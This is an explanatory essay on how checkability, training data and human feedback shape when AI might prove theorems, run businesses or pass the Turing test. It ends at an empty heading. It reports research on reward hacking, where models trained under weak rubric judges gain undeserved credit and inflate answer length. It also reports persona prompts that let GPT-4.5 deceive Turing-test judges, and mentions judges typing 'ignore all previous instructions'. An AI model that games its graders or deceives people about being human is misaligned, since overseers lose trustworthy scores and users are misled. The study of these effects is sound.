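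Conversations are cheap by comparison. Running one channel for a year takes 8,760 hours of judging, or between four and five full-time jobs, and as many hours again from the people who play the human. An AI company could easily pay for that. But the results are noisy, because each conversation yields one verdict from a judge who may have guessed. If judges pick one version of a model as the human 45% of the time and another version 50% of the time, a developer would need roughly 1,600 conversations with each version to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. The channel could therefore support only about 33 such comparisons a year.

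Developers can simulate the business, so that 90 days of trading pass in minutes and every attempt starts from the same position. But the score then measures success with simulated customers, and a model may learn to exploit the ways they differ from real ones. Simulation is also not an option in every field. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes faithful digital simulators as infeasible in medicine.

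Ordinary office tasks can be hard to check even when they take only minutes. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of finding one number in a particular table in each of a million PDF files. To check an answer, a person has to open the file, find the table and read the number, which means repeating the whole task. Similarly, properly verifying a translated paragraph requires translating it again. An AI that runs a business would do many such tasks, and it would be hard to tell from the monthly profit which ones it had done badly.

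### The best attempt and the average attempt

Checking is also useful after training, when people use the model. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes between having checkable practice problems and being able to check a solution to the problem one wants to solve. Competition mathematics offers plenty of checkable practice problems because developers have the answer keys. Without the key, checking a short numerical answer can be almost as hard as working it out. An open problem has no key, so a model trained only on problems with answer keys might produce a thousand different answers and leave mathematicians to find out which, if any, was right. Lean solves this by checking the proof itself.

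AlphaEvolve, a Google system, relies entirely on being able to check solutions. It proposes solutions, scores them with a program and searches for better ones. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A system only has to become very good at this one puzzle to do its job, even if it is useless at everything else.

With a reliable check, one success among many attempts counts in full. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

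1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% after 10,000. If somebody pays for enough attempts, a system can therefore be almost always right even when its model is wrong on nearly every attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a model cannot solve half of the conjectures it faces, and each attempt at the other half has a 1-in-500 chance of success. The average chance is still 1 in 1,000, but at least one of 10,000 attempts at a randomly chosen conjecture will now succeed only half the time. Training can make the problem worse. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, so later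 attempts may repeat earlier mistakes.

When a search relies on many attempts that rarely succeed, the check must also be extremely accurate, so Lean's reliability matters as much as its speed. Ten thousand attempts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, should yield about ten correct proofs. A checker that wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000 would let through about ten more, so about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If it accepted one bad proof in ten, the ten correct proofs would be mixed in with about 1,000 bad ones.

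Wei's *AI research is a max-performance domain* describes careers that work similarly. An AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years. Wei contrasts this with a soccer defender, who can lose the whole game with a single mistake. Proving theorems resembles the researcher's career because a failed attempt uses some computing time but does no other harm.

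A conversational test is usually scored by how often judges mistake the machine for the person, so a model that is convincing in only one conversation out of a thousand will fail. It can't hold a thousand conversations and submit the best, but it could write several replies at each turn and send the one it rates highest. Motwani and colleagues tested this kind of selection on short stories, with a model choosing among its own drafts. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the chosen drafts to single attempts more than half the time even with only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts.

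A business has to pay for its failures. In Suleyman's business test, a success turns $100,000 into $1 million. If every failure loses the full stake, the AI must succeed at least one time in ten for its owner to break even. If it succeeded only one time in 1,000, the owner would stake an average of $100 million for each $1 million returned.

The business test has a weakness if one success is enough to pass. A gambler who made perfectly fair bets until the money reached $1 million or ran out would also succeed one time in ten. By the formula above, ten such gamblers betting separately would have a 65% chance of producing at least one winner. Someone who ran ten AI traders and announced only the best result would therefore have shown very little.

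### Whether verifier's law is true

Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks include hardly any tasks that are hard to check, and their history can't show that AI learns such tasks more slowly. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox, that the examples people remember are a biased sample, applies here too.

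Some tasks are also very easy to check but remain unsolved. A computer can multiply two 400-digit prime numbers in an instant, and it can just as quickly check a claim to have recovered them from their product. Yet nobody has published a practical way to recover them with existing computers, and much encryption depends on that difficulty. A long random password is similarly hard to guess, even though a login page checks each guess immediately.

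Wei can reply that the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but people seldom know in advance which tasks those are. Mathematicians have not proved that factoring large numbers must be slow, so if AI fails to do it quickly, the task may be infeasible or AI may not have found a fast method yet. A defender of the law could count every solved task as evidence for it and excuse every unsolved one. Wei predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved in the next few years, but if one remains unsolved after that, a defender could still say it was not solvable.

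The law is also little help in ranking tasks that are equally easy to check. Lean can check proofs of both a minor conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, so a forecaster who looked only at checkability would have no reason to expect one proof before the other.

For training to work, a model must also sometimes succeed, or at least fail by different amounts. In the password example, a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, so the guesser learns nothing from a million failures. The same happens in reinforcement learning when every attempt at a problem scores zero.

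Whether an easy check is useful for training depends on the model as well as the task. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a programming task with 14 requirements that a program could check. The author thinks the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards in 2023, because the models' attempts were so far from correct that a checker could hardly have told them apart. Once models began to produce partly working programs, the same requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. This supports Barnett's decision to require relevant pretraining data as well as an easy check, since pretraining makes the first partial successes possible.

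It is therefore safer to treat verifiability as one influence on the order in which AI learns tasks than as a guarantee that AI will learn them. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports a similar view from Karpathy, who thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly sets the order. He adds that much depends on what AI companies choose to train on, and cites the large improvement in chess between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If customers will pay for a task that is hard to check, a company might train heavily on it and ignore one that is easier to check but that nobody wants.

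### Training when no program can check the answer

Language models can judge attempts at tasks that programs cannot score, including conversation and much of business. Without model judges, reinforcement learning on these tasks would largely depend on slow and expensive human ratings. Barnett's definition of pure reasoning tasks includes those that a model can judge reliably. He pointed to a 1975 paper by the philosopher Paul Grice, whose argument is widely regarded as strong although nobody can formally verify it. He thought that reasoning models might improve legal writing and financial modelling because their quality can also be judged without formal verification. How much work counts as pure reasoning therefore depends on how good the judges are.

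A common method is to give the judge a rubric, a checklist written for the particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version of their method, each item has a weight w, the judge sets c to 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

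r = Σ (w × c) ÷ Σ w

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and items for avoiding a common error 0.9. If a rubric had one item of each kind, an answer that missed only the important one would score 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single item that a program can check.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, their method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training with a judge that had no rubric. Rubrics clearly help a judge, but this comparison doesn't show how reliable a judge with a rubric is.

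*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. The researchers trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit were rejected by all three markers.

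With the weak judge, the share of new credit on medical questions that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. This judge often gave credit when an answer covered only one part of a two-part item or just mentioned the right topic. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge removed most of the problem, but a substantial part remained.

The rubrics themselves caused a second problem. After training with the strong judge, the three markers preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.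 It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer can go wrong. The reversal is too large to dismiss, although the markers were also models and may share some biases, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

The result also depends on which model does the judging. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with the same rubrics under five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to 0.296 with the worst judge and 0.339 with the best. Combining two judges, and ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed, raised it to 0.364. Some judges also rewarded length. Under one, 97% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. By contrast, independent versions of Lean's kernel should accept and reject the same proofs.

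Success is harder to check in creative writing, because readers disagree about what makes a story good. Motwani and colleagues found that training against a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, as the model learned to write what the judge scored highly. They instead had the judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, compare pairs of stories rather than mark each one. They also added the criteria one at a time, every 100 steps, giving each new one half of the total weight. With these changes, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

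This is good evidence that a model can improve without human ratings during training, even at a task that no program can check. But the original model was small, with about 4 billion adjustable numbers, and beating its stories is much easier than matching a good human writer's. The method also works by changing the target before the model learns to exploit it. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on training models to write code, similarly concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as the model gets stronger. With Lean, by contrast, they can keep the same check as the model progresses from school exercises to research.

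Success in a conversational Turing test may be easier to check than success in story writing, because the goal is to resemble a person and developers have plenty of human text for comparison. They can train a judge to distinguish human text from a model's, then reward the model for fooling it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training a model this way on expert writing. The judge eventually could no longer distinguish the model's text from the experts', but the training had also distorted the model's sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons. The researchers corrected these distortions with rewards that a program could compute. A model that fools its training judge may therefore still have habits that a careful human judge would notice.

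A judge could score a business plan long before its market results are known. Goel and colleagues did something similar for science, where running every proposed experiment would be too slow and expensive. They extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers and trained a model to write plans. In a study that took 225 hours of work, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. But nobody carried out the plans, so the study shows only that experts preferred them. Experts could also prefer a shop's pricing plan that then loses money.

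A business does eventually produce an objective result. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than those that are hard to check for other reasons. On that view, AI could pass the business test before the conversational one, because profit is an objective measure and the conversational test relies on fallible judges. However, this argument covers only what a model can learn from scores, and a model learns most of what it knows about conversation in pretraining, where nobody scores its replies.

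## What training data and human feedback supply for each milestone

When no program can score a model's attempts, developers rely on records of people doing the task and on people's ratings of the model's output. People have written down vast amounts of conversation. Mathematicians have published a large literature, but few proofs that software can check. Traders seldom write down how they reach their decisions.

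### Conversation

Pretraining suits conversation because every recorded exchange includes the replies a model learns to predict. After a model has read four messages in a forum thread, the fifth shows what a person wrote next, and nobody has to judge whether it was a good reply. If the goal is to pass as a person, a typical reply is as useful as a wise one, so even dull or badly spelled messages help.

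The record has gaps, because nobody transcribes most spoken conversation and public text over-represents people who like to write. The text also comes from millions of writers, whereas a judge expects to be talking to one person. A model trained on it may therefore contradict itself, for example by claiming to live in Leeds in its second message and complaining about the Chicago winter in its ninth. A longer test gives the judge more chances to catch such contradictions.

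Developers then use human feedback to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, describes the early method in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*: a rater saw a couple of the model's responses and selected the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The scores should predict the raters' choices by this formula:

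P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If reply a scores 1 point more than reply b, the formula predicts that a fraction 1/(1 + e^−1) of raters, or about 73 in 100, will choose reply a. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 predict the same choices as 1 and 0. Once the predictions roughly match the raters' choices, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that it tends to produce high-scoring replies.

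The formula puts everyone's opinions on a single scale. If a beats b by 1 point and b beats c by 1 point, then a must beat c by 2 points, or 88% of the time, whatever raters would say if they compared a and c directly. The formula also treats a 50–50 split the same way whether no rater cares or two camps disagree strongly. It measures only preference, so if a confident wrong answer persuades raters, that answer gets the higher score.

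Ratings can make a model sound less like a person because raters usually judge it as an assistant. If someone typed "what's 4,817 times 396?", most people would say they had no idea, or ask why. A rater who wants help will prefer an instant, polite answer of 1,907,532, but that answer would immediately make a judge in a conversational Turing test suspect a machine. Endless patience and a ready answer on every subject are also good qualities in an assistant that would help a judge identify the machine.

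Training towards a high score also reduces variety. Suppose that half of the people who receive a certain message reply warmly and half curtly, and that 60% of raters prefer the warm reply. By the formula, the warm reply scores about 0.41 points more. A model trained only to maximise its score would be warm every time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, and in the ideal case the probability of each reply becomes proportional to

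P₀ × exp(r/β)

P₀ is the probability that the pretrained model would give that reply, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. The model is warm 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. At the lower value, a mild preference among raters makes the model almost always warm, and a judge who has used chatbots may recognise that manner.

Developers could ask raters which of two replies a person is more likely to have written, instead of which is more helpful, and the same formula would then push the model towards human habits. These ratings would stop helping once raters could no longer tell the difference. Developers can also undo some of the assistant's manner more easily by instructing the model to play a particular person. AI companies earn their money from assistants and have little reason to train a model to pass for human, which is a better reason to expect the conversational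 milestone late than a shortage of data.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians have also left a large written record, but software can't check most of it. zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical literature, had nearly 5 million entries in 2024 (European Mathematical Society, 2025). *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11.7 million theorems, lemmas and similar statements from mathematics papers posted online. It also extracted 388,105 formal definitions, theorems and other declarations from 25 Lean projects, about one for every 30 statements in the papers. Most of these declarations come from Mathlib, which had 257,563 theorems and 759 contributors in February 2026, according to *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (Gießing, Satpute and colleagues, 2026).

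The imbalance is probably worse than 30 to 1 for research mathematics. When Kurgan and colleagues searched the papers for the closest match to each formal declaration, an AI judge confirmed only 47,952 matches, about 12% of the declarations. Lean's coverage is strongest in foundational and university-level material, which research papers mostly take for granted.

Models can learn a great deal from the informal mathematical literature, including which techniques specialists use on which kinds of problem. But a published proof leaves out the approaches that failed, and any errors that reviewers missed are unmarked.

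Models can generate formal proofs to make up for the shortage of existing ones. A developer has a model try many times to prove each statement in a large set written in Lean, then trains the model on the proofs that Lean accepts. The improved model then proves some statements it could not prove before, and those proofs become training data for another round. People need to provide or approve the statements, but they don't have to write the proofs.

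*MathlibLemma* (2026) shows the first half of this process on a small scale. An AI system attempted 4,028 statements of facts missing from Mathlib and produced 1,506 proofs (37%) that passed the checks. The researchers ran Lean and also screened out proofs that relied on unfinished placeholders or added new assumptions. Without that screen, a model trained on its own output could learn to use these shortcuts. Leading provers go much further. According to *FormaTheoria* (2026), AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover and Aristotle use different combinations of machine-made data, feedback from the checker and search.

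The statements must be the right difficulty. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people involved in building training tasks. Several said a model should succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Below that, it has almost nothing to learn from. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may discard the task for harder ones. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems just beyond what the model can reliably do, and mathematics has problems at every level from school exercises to open conjectures.

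The stock of formal proofs is also growing quickly. *FormaTheoria* describes a single project, based on results from books and papers, with more than 994,000 lines of Lean. That is over half of the 1.9 million lines reported for all of Mathlib in 2025. Gießing and colleagues counted nearly 2.2 million lines in Mathlib by February 2026. According to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. If models can convert published proofs at that rate, the informal literature will become a source of formal data too.

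Lean provides no measure of whether a true statement was worth proving. A machine could list true statements forever, so somebody has to decide which ones to pursue. Gangloff tested whether a model could learn this judgement from choices mathematicians had already made, which act as a kind of human feedback that nobody had to collect. Mathlib's contributors list the main results of many files, curators link some theorems to lists of famous ones, and a few theorems have names, such as Fermat's little theorem.

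Gangloff's model ranked a listed main result above an unlisted theorem from the same subfield in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It used features such as the length of a theorem's statement and proof and the range of subfields the proof draws on. A language model that saw only the statements scored 76%, and combining the two methods gave 81%. Data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve accuracy, so a machine could make this judgement as soon as it had a proof.

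However, people had already decided that every theorem in this test was worth writing down. Picking the best from a collection of worthwhile theorems is easier than finding a worthwhile one among millions of random truths. Gangloff thinks models still work towards objectives that people set, and that they do not yet explore without an objective.

Lean doesn't require a proof to explain anything either. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written proofs with Mathlib. If a proof repeats a piece of reasoning, its author can shorten it by proving that piece once and reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening possible this way, and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Among proofs that use no automated tactics (commands that make Lean fill in steps), the figures are 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. OpenAI's proofs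 also contain many unnecessary intermediate claims, and 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors write theorems for other people to reuse, and a short proof isn't always a clear one. Still, the gap is what one would expect if training rewarded a model only for proofs that Lean accepts. Human feedback could help, since a mathematician can say which of two correct proofs explains more. Such feedback is scarce in frontier research, where a new proof may have only a handful of qualified readers.

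These gaps matter less for the milestone than for mathematics as a whole. People have already stated the famous open problems and agreed that they are interesting, and a correct proof passes even if it isn't illuminating. A milestone such as "an AI founds a new branch of mathematics" would depend much more on judgements that current training data barely covers.

### Commerce

Businesses keep plenty of records, including contracts, accounts, price lists and customer reviews, but most show results without showing how people achieved them. In Barnett's video-editing example, from the Epoch AI essay, a finished video doesn't contain the twenty versions of a scene that an editor rejected. It also doesn't contain the reason for cutting half a second earlier, which even the editor might explain only by saying that it felt right.

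Data on office work has the same gap. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes finished financial models in Excel from records of experts building them step by step. More finished spreadsheets would not supply those records.

An AI could try to learn by running a business, but results arrive late and depend partly on luck. Suppose 5% of visitors to an online shop buy a lamp at its current price and 5.5% would buy it at a slightly lower one. To detect the difference reliably, the owner would have to show each price to about 31,000 visitors, which would take about ten months at 200 visitors a day. By then a competitor may have cut its prices, or the lamp may have gone out of fashion. Old sales records are little help, because they show only how many lamps sold at the price the shop charged and, unlike mathematical proofs, they can go out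 of date.

People's ratings can fill part of the gap. A lawyer can judge whether a contract is well drafted, and a banker can find the mistake in a spreadsheet. Their feedback can therefore teach a model to produce work that professionals would accept. It is much less useful for decisions that professionals often get wrong themselves, such as which product will sell.

AI laboratories now buy much of the missing data. Foody says that in 2024 the market began to shift from crowdsourced ratings to work by experts such as lawyers, doctors and bankers, who write tasks and the criteria for grading them. His company's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, about as much as 4,800 full-time workers. He prices tasks at $50 to $10,000 each and says some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

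These are a supplier's own claims, and the largest can't be typical. At $2,000 each, a price Foody also mentions, 50,000 tasks a month would cost $100 million. His host put Mercor's revenue from all customers at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month. Other evidence supports the general scale. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task from several people in the industry. They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments.

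Many of these environments are simulated workplaces. Each combines the documents and messages of an imagined company, working copies of software such as Slack or Excel, and tasks with a way to grade the results. For one of Mercor's environments, lawyers from large firms invented a case based on a project they had worked on and outlined all the emails and files it would involve. AI models helped write the documents. The model in training has to search these documents to work out an oil-tanker company's maximum liability. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, according to figures Barber and Denain collected, while a good copy of a product as complex as Slack may cost $300,000.

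Experts write the grading criteria because, in Foody's view, models can't reliably identify their own mistakes. A model that wrote the criteria might get half of them wrong, which would make the scores too noisy for training. He names mathematics as a rare exception.

This kind of training can work quickly. Mercor trained an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks using about $500,000 of computing power, and the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. That is a large gain for the money, but the result comes from Mercor, which sells the tasks, and the score is still far too low for a client to rely on the model.

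Simulated workplaces have faults that Lean doesn't. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful, and interviewees consistently named reward hacking as a leading concern. The simulations also leave out much of what running a business involves. Foody says developers mostly don't train agents on tasks longer than ten hours. He also says that most people report that 60% or 70% of their work tasks involve other people, while perhaps 1% of AI tests measure how well a model deals with them. His numbers are rough, but an AI taking the business test would have to work for months and deal with suppliers and customers.

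Some companies have tried to record real work instead. OpenAI asked contractors to upload work from their past or current jobs. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026) says the purpose was to test models, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says it was also to train them. The contractors had to include the original request with the finished work, but these don't show a model the steps in between.

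Meta tried to capture the steps of computer work by recording US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. The company told staff in April 2026 that its models still struggled with basics such as choosing from dropdown menus. Even a complete recording, though, would show which button an employee clicked but not why. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the recording, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the program in June after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. In September the program was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

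### Whether better learning algorithms could overcome the shortage

Barnett expects that most valuable work won't be automated for a long time because such data is hard to collect. Forethought argues that a shortage of data will slow progress without stopping it, because AI won't always need so many examples. In this scenario, AI first becomes able to do AI research, where companies already have the relevant data in their own offices. Rapid research then produces a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in each job then recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job.

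According to the essay, an algorithm developed on digital tasks could still work in the messier real world, because an algorithm may transfer well to new tasks even when the models it trains do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. Similarly, people learn string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savanna.

The essay concedes that missing data could delay the first step, because good judgement about research is also poorly documented. Once AI starts to invent techniques, it will lack the millions of human-written explanations that helped it learn the old ones. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. The essay suggests paying them more than the advantage is worth, or training an AI that only they can use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a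 year of the burst in AI research. Meta's experience suggests that employees may resist even when their employer is willing.

The 300 years of experience would also be less useful than they sound, because no recording would last longer than four months. None would show whether a supplier chosen in January let the company down in December. A better algorithm also can't extract information that noisy results don't contain. In the lamp example, it might use data from other shops to make a better first guess, but it would still have to wait to see how customers responded. Human shopkeepers face the same limits and many make a profit, so an AI could too. The limits are a greater obstacle in Suleyman's business test, which requires a tenfold return.

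Barnett and Forethought disagree more about timing than about order. Barnett expects proofs first because mathematics has relevant data and proofs are easy to check. If Barnett is right, an AI that proves famous theorems may be years ahead of one that can reliably run a business. In Forethought's scenario, AI also trains on research, mathematics and programming before it learns most other jobs. Much of the theorem-proving AI's lead could then disappear within about a year of the burst in AI research, but only if the shortage of data doesn't prevent the burst from starting.

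## Passing for human in conversation

AI companies have little commercial reason to train a model to pass for a person, but researchers have found that written instructions can make some existing models convincing. Whether those models have passed the Turing test depends on which version of the test is used, because Turing left many of the rules open.

### Turing's rules and his prediction

Turing began with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman exchange written messages with a judge, who can't see them and knows them only as X and Y. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the judge, and the judge must say which is which. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) quote him asking whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the original game. The machine's pass mark was therefore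 the men's success rate. If men fool the judge in 40% of games, the machine has to do so in 40% too.

The better-known numbers come from the same 1950 paper, in which Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. The organisers of a 2014 event treated it as the criterion and announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said a real pass would take at least 100 years.

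Anyone who runs the test today has to settle details that Turing left out, starting with the number of parties. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one candidate and says whether it is human. The score means little without knowing how often judges recognise real people as human. In an experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, judges took GPT-4 for a person 49.7% of the time, below the 66% rate for real people. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine and knows that exactly one is human. If judges pick the machine as the human half the time, they can't tell the two apart.

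The organisers must also decide how long the conversation lasts and who judges it. Turing said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines, but many people who want a demanding test would insist on experts. Finally, somebody has to give the model a persona prompt, which is a set of instructions to play a particular kind of person. Without one, a model tends to write like the helpful assistant that human feedback trained it to be.

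### The tests that GPT-4.5 passed

The best evidence that a machine can pass for human comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen first released the results of their five-minute tests in 2025. They ran the experiment twice, with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They preregistered both experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses in advance.

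Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human candidate. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes before deciding which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

The machines included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows the percentage of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

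| Machine | Persona? | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges were not significantly better than chance at finding the human. Under this rule, any machine could pass if careless judges guessed every time. The study included ELIZA to rule that out, and judges picked the human over ELIZA about three times in four. A small sample can also hide a real difference. LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games against undergraduates are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's pass doesn't depend on this leniency, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

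Jones and Bergen doubled GPT-4.5's score by telling it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they left out this persona, they still told each model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, but neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA. They had also chosen the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so some of the credit belongs to them.

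They don't think this undermines the result. ELIZA's behaviour also comes from instructions a person wrote, and a developer could train the same manner into a model permanently. Temtsin and colleagues are more suspicious. They compare personas with Eugene Goostman, whose age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes, and note that the prompt in an earlier two-party experiment included an instruction to be bad at maths. A modest character surely helps, but in a three-party test the judge is also talking to a real person, so the machine has to seem more human than that person, not just have an excuse for sounding odd.

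### Why a score above 50% is odd

A perfect imitation of the people in the test would score 50%, because judges would be unable to tell the two apart. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so judges were noticing a difference between it and the human candidates but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines write. A machine can match a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judges, for example, judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be sarcastic or rude. The researchers add that people differ in how human they seem to strangers, so one person could beat another in the test. The human candidates might have equalled GPT-4.5 if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who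 uses slang.

This makes a score of 73% less secure than it looks. Participants received no feedback between rounds. Judges who learned that the slangy candidate was usually the machine might start picking the other one as the human, and the score could fall well below 50%. Feedback would not help judges if the machine were truly indistinguishable from a person.

The judges could also have used better tactics. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. Judges who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate.

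Jones and Bergen later ran a third preregistered experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations, in which judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. Both language models again passed, with judges choosing GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA.

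Longer conversations may still have helped the judges a little. LLaMa was the only language model in both tests, and its score among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. With about 150 games in each condition, that drop could easily be due to chance.

### A test without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. To follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, they set no time limit and also ran the game between a man and a woman to get the comparison he asked for. The 185 participants sat in separate rooms on campus, and each took part only once. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model.

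GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's own criterion, which compares how often judges choose wrongly when a machine plays with how often they do when a man plays against a woman. One judge in 37 (3%) mistook the machine for the person, while 21 of 37 (57%) chose wrongly in the games between a man and a woman.

The researchers conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain them. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, but they found no relationship between the length of a game and whether the judge was right. That is only weak evidence against an effect of time, because the machine fooled just one judge. However, LLaMa and GPT-5 did pass at 15 minutes.

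The model and its instructions are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It was instructed to be a Canterbury student who makes frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language", which is nearly the opposite of the slang that worked in San Diego. The closest equivalent in Jones and Bergen's experiments is GPT-4o without a persona, which won only 21% of games.

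That still leaves a gap between 3% and 21%, which differences between the judges may partly explain. ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games, which suggests that some of Jones and Bergen's judges were inattentive or guessing. People who come to a laboratory, practise the procedure and play one game with no time limit probably try harder. Testing GPT-5 or a newer model with the Canterbury procedure would help to separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have done so. Temtsin and colleagues suggested that a repeat might not be worthwhile until several more generations of models had been released, but the 15-minute results make that advice hard to accept.

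### The Finnish test

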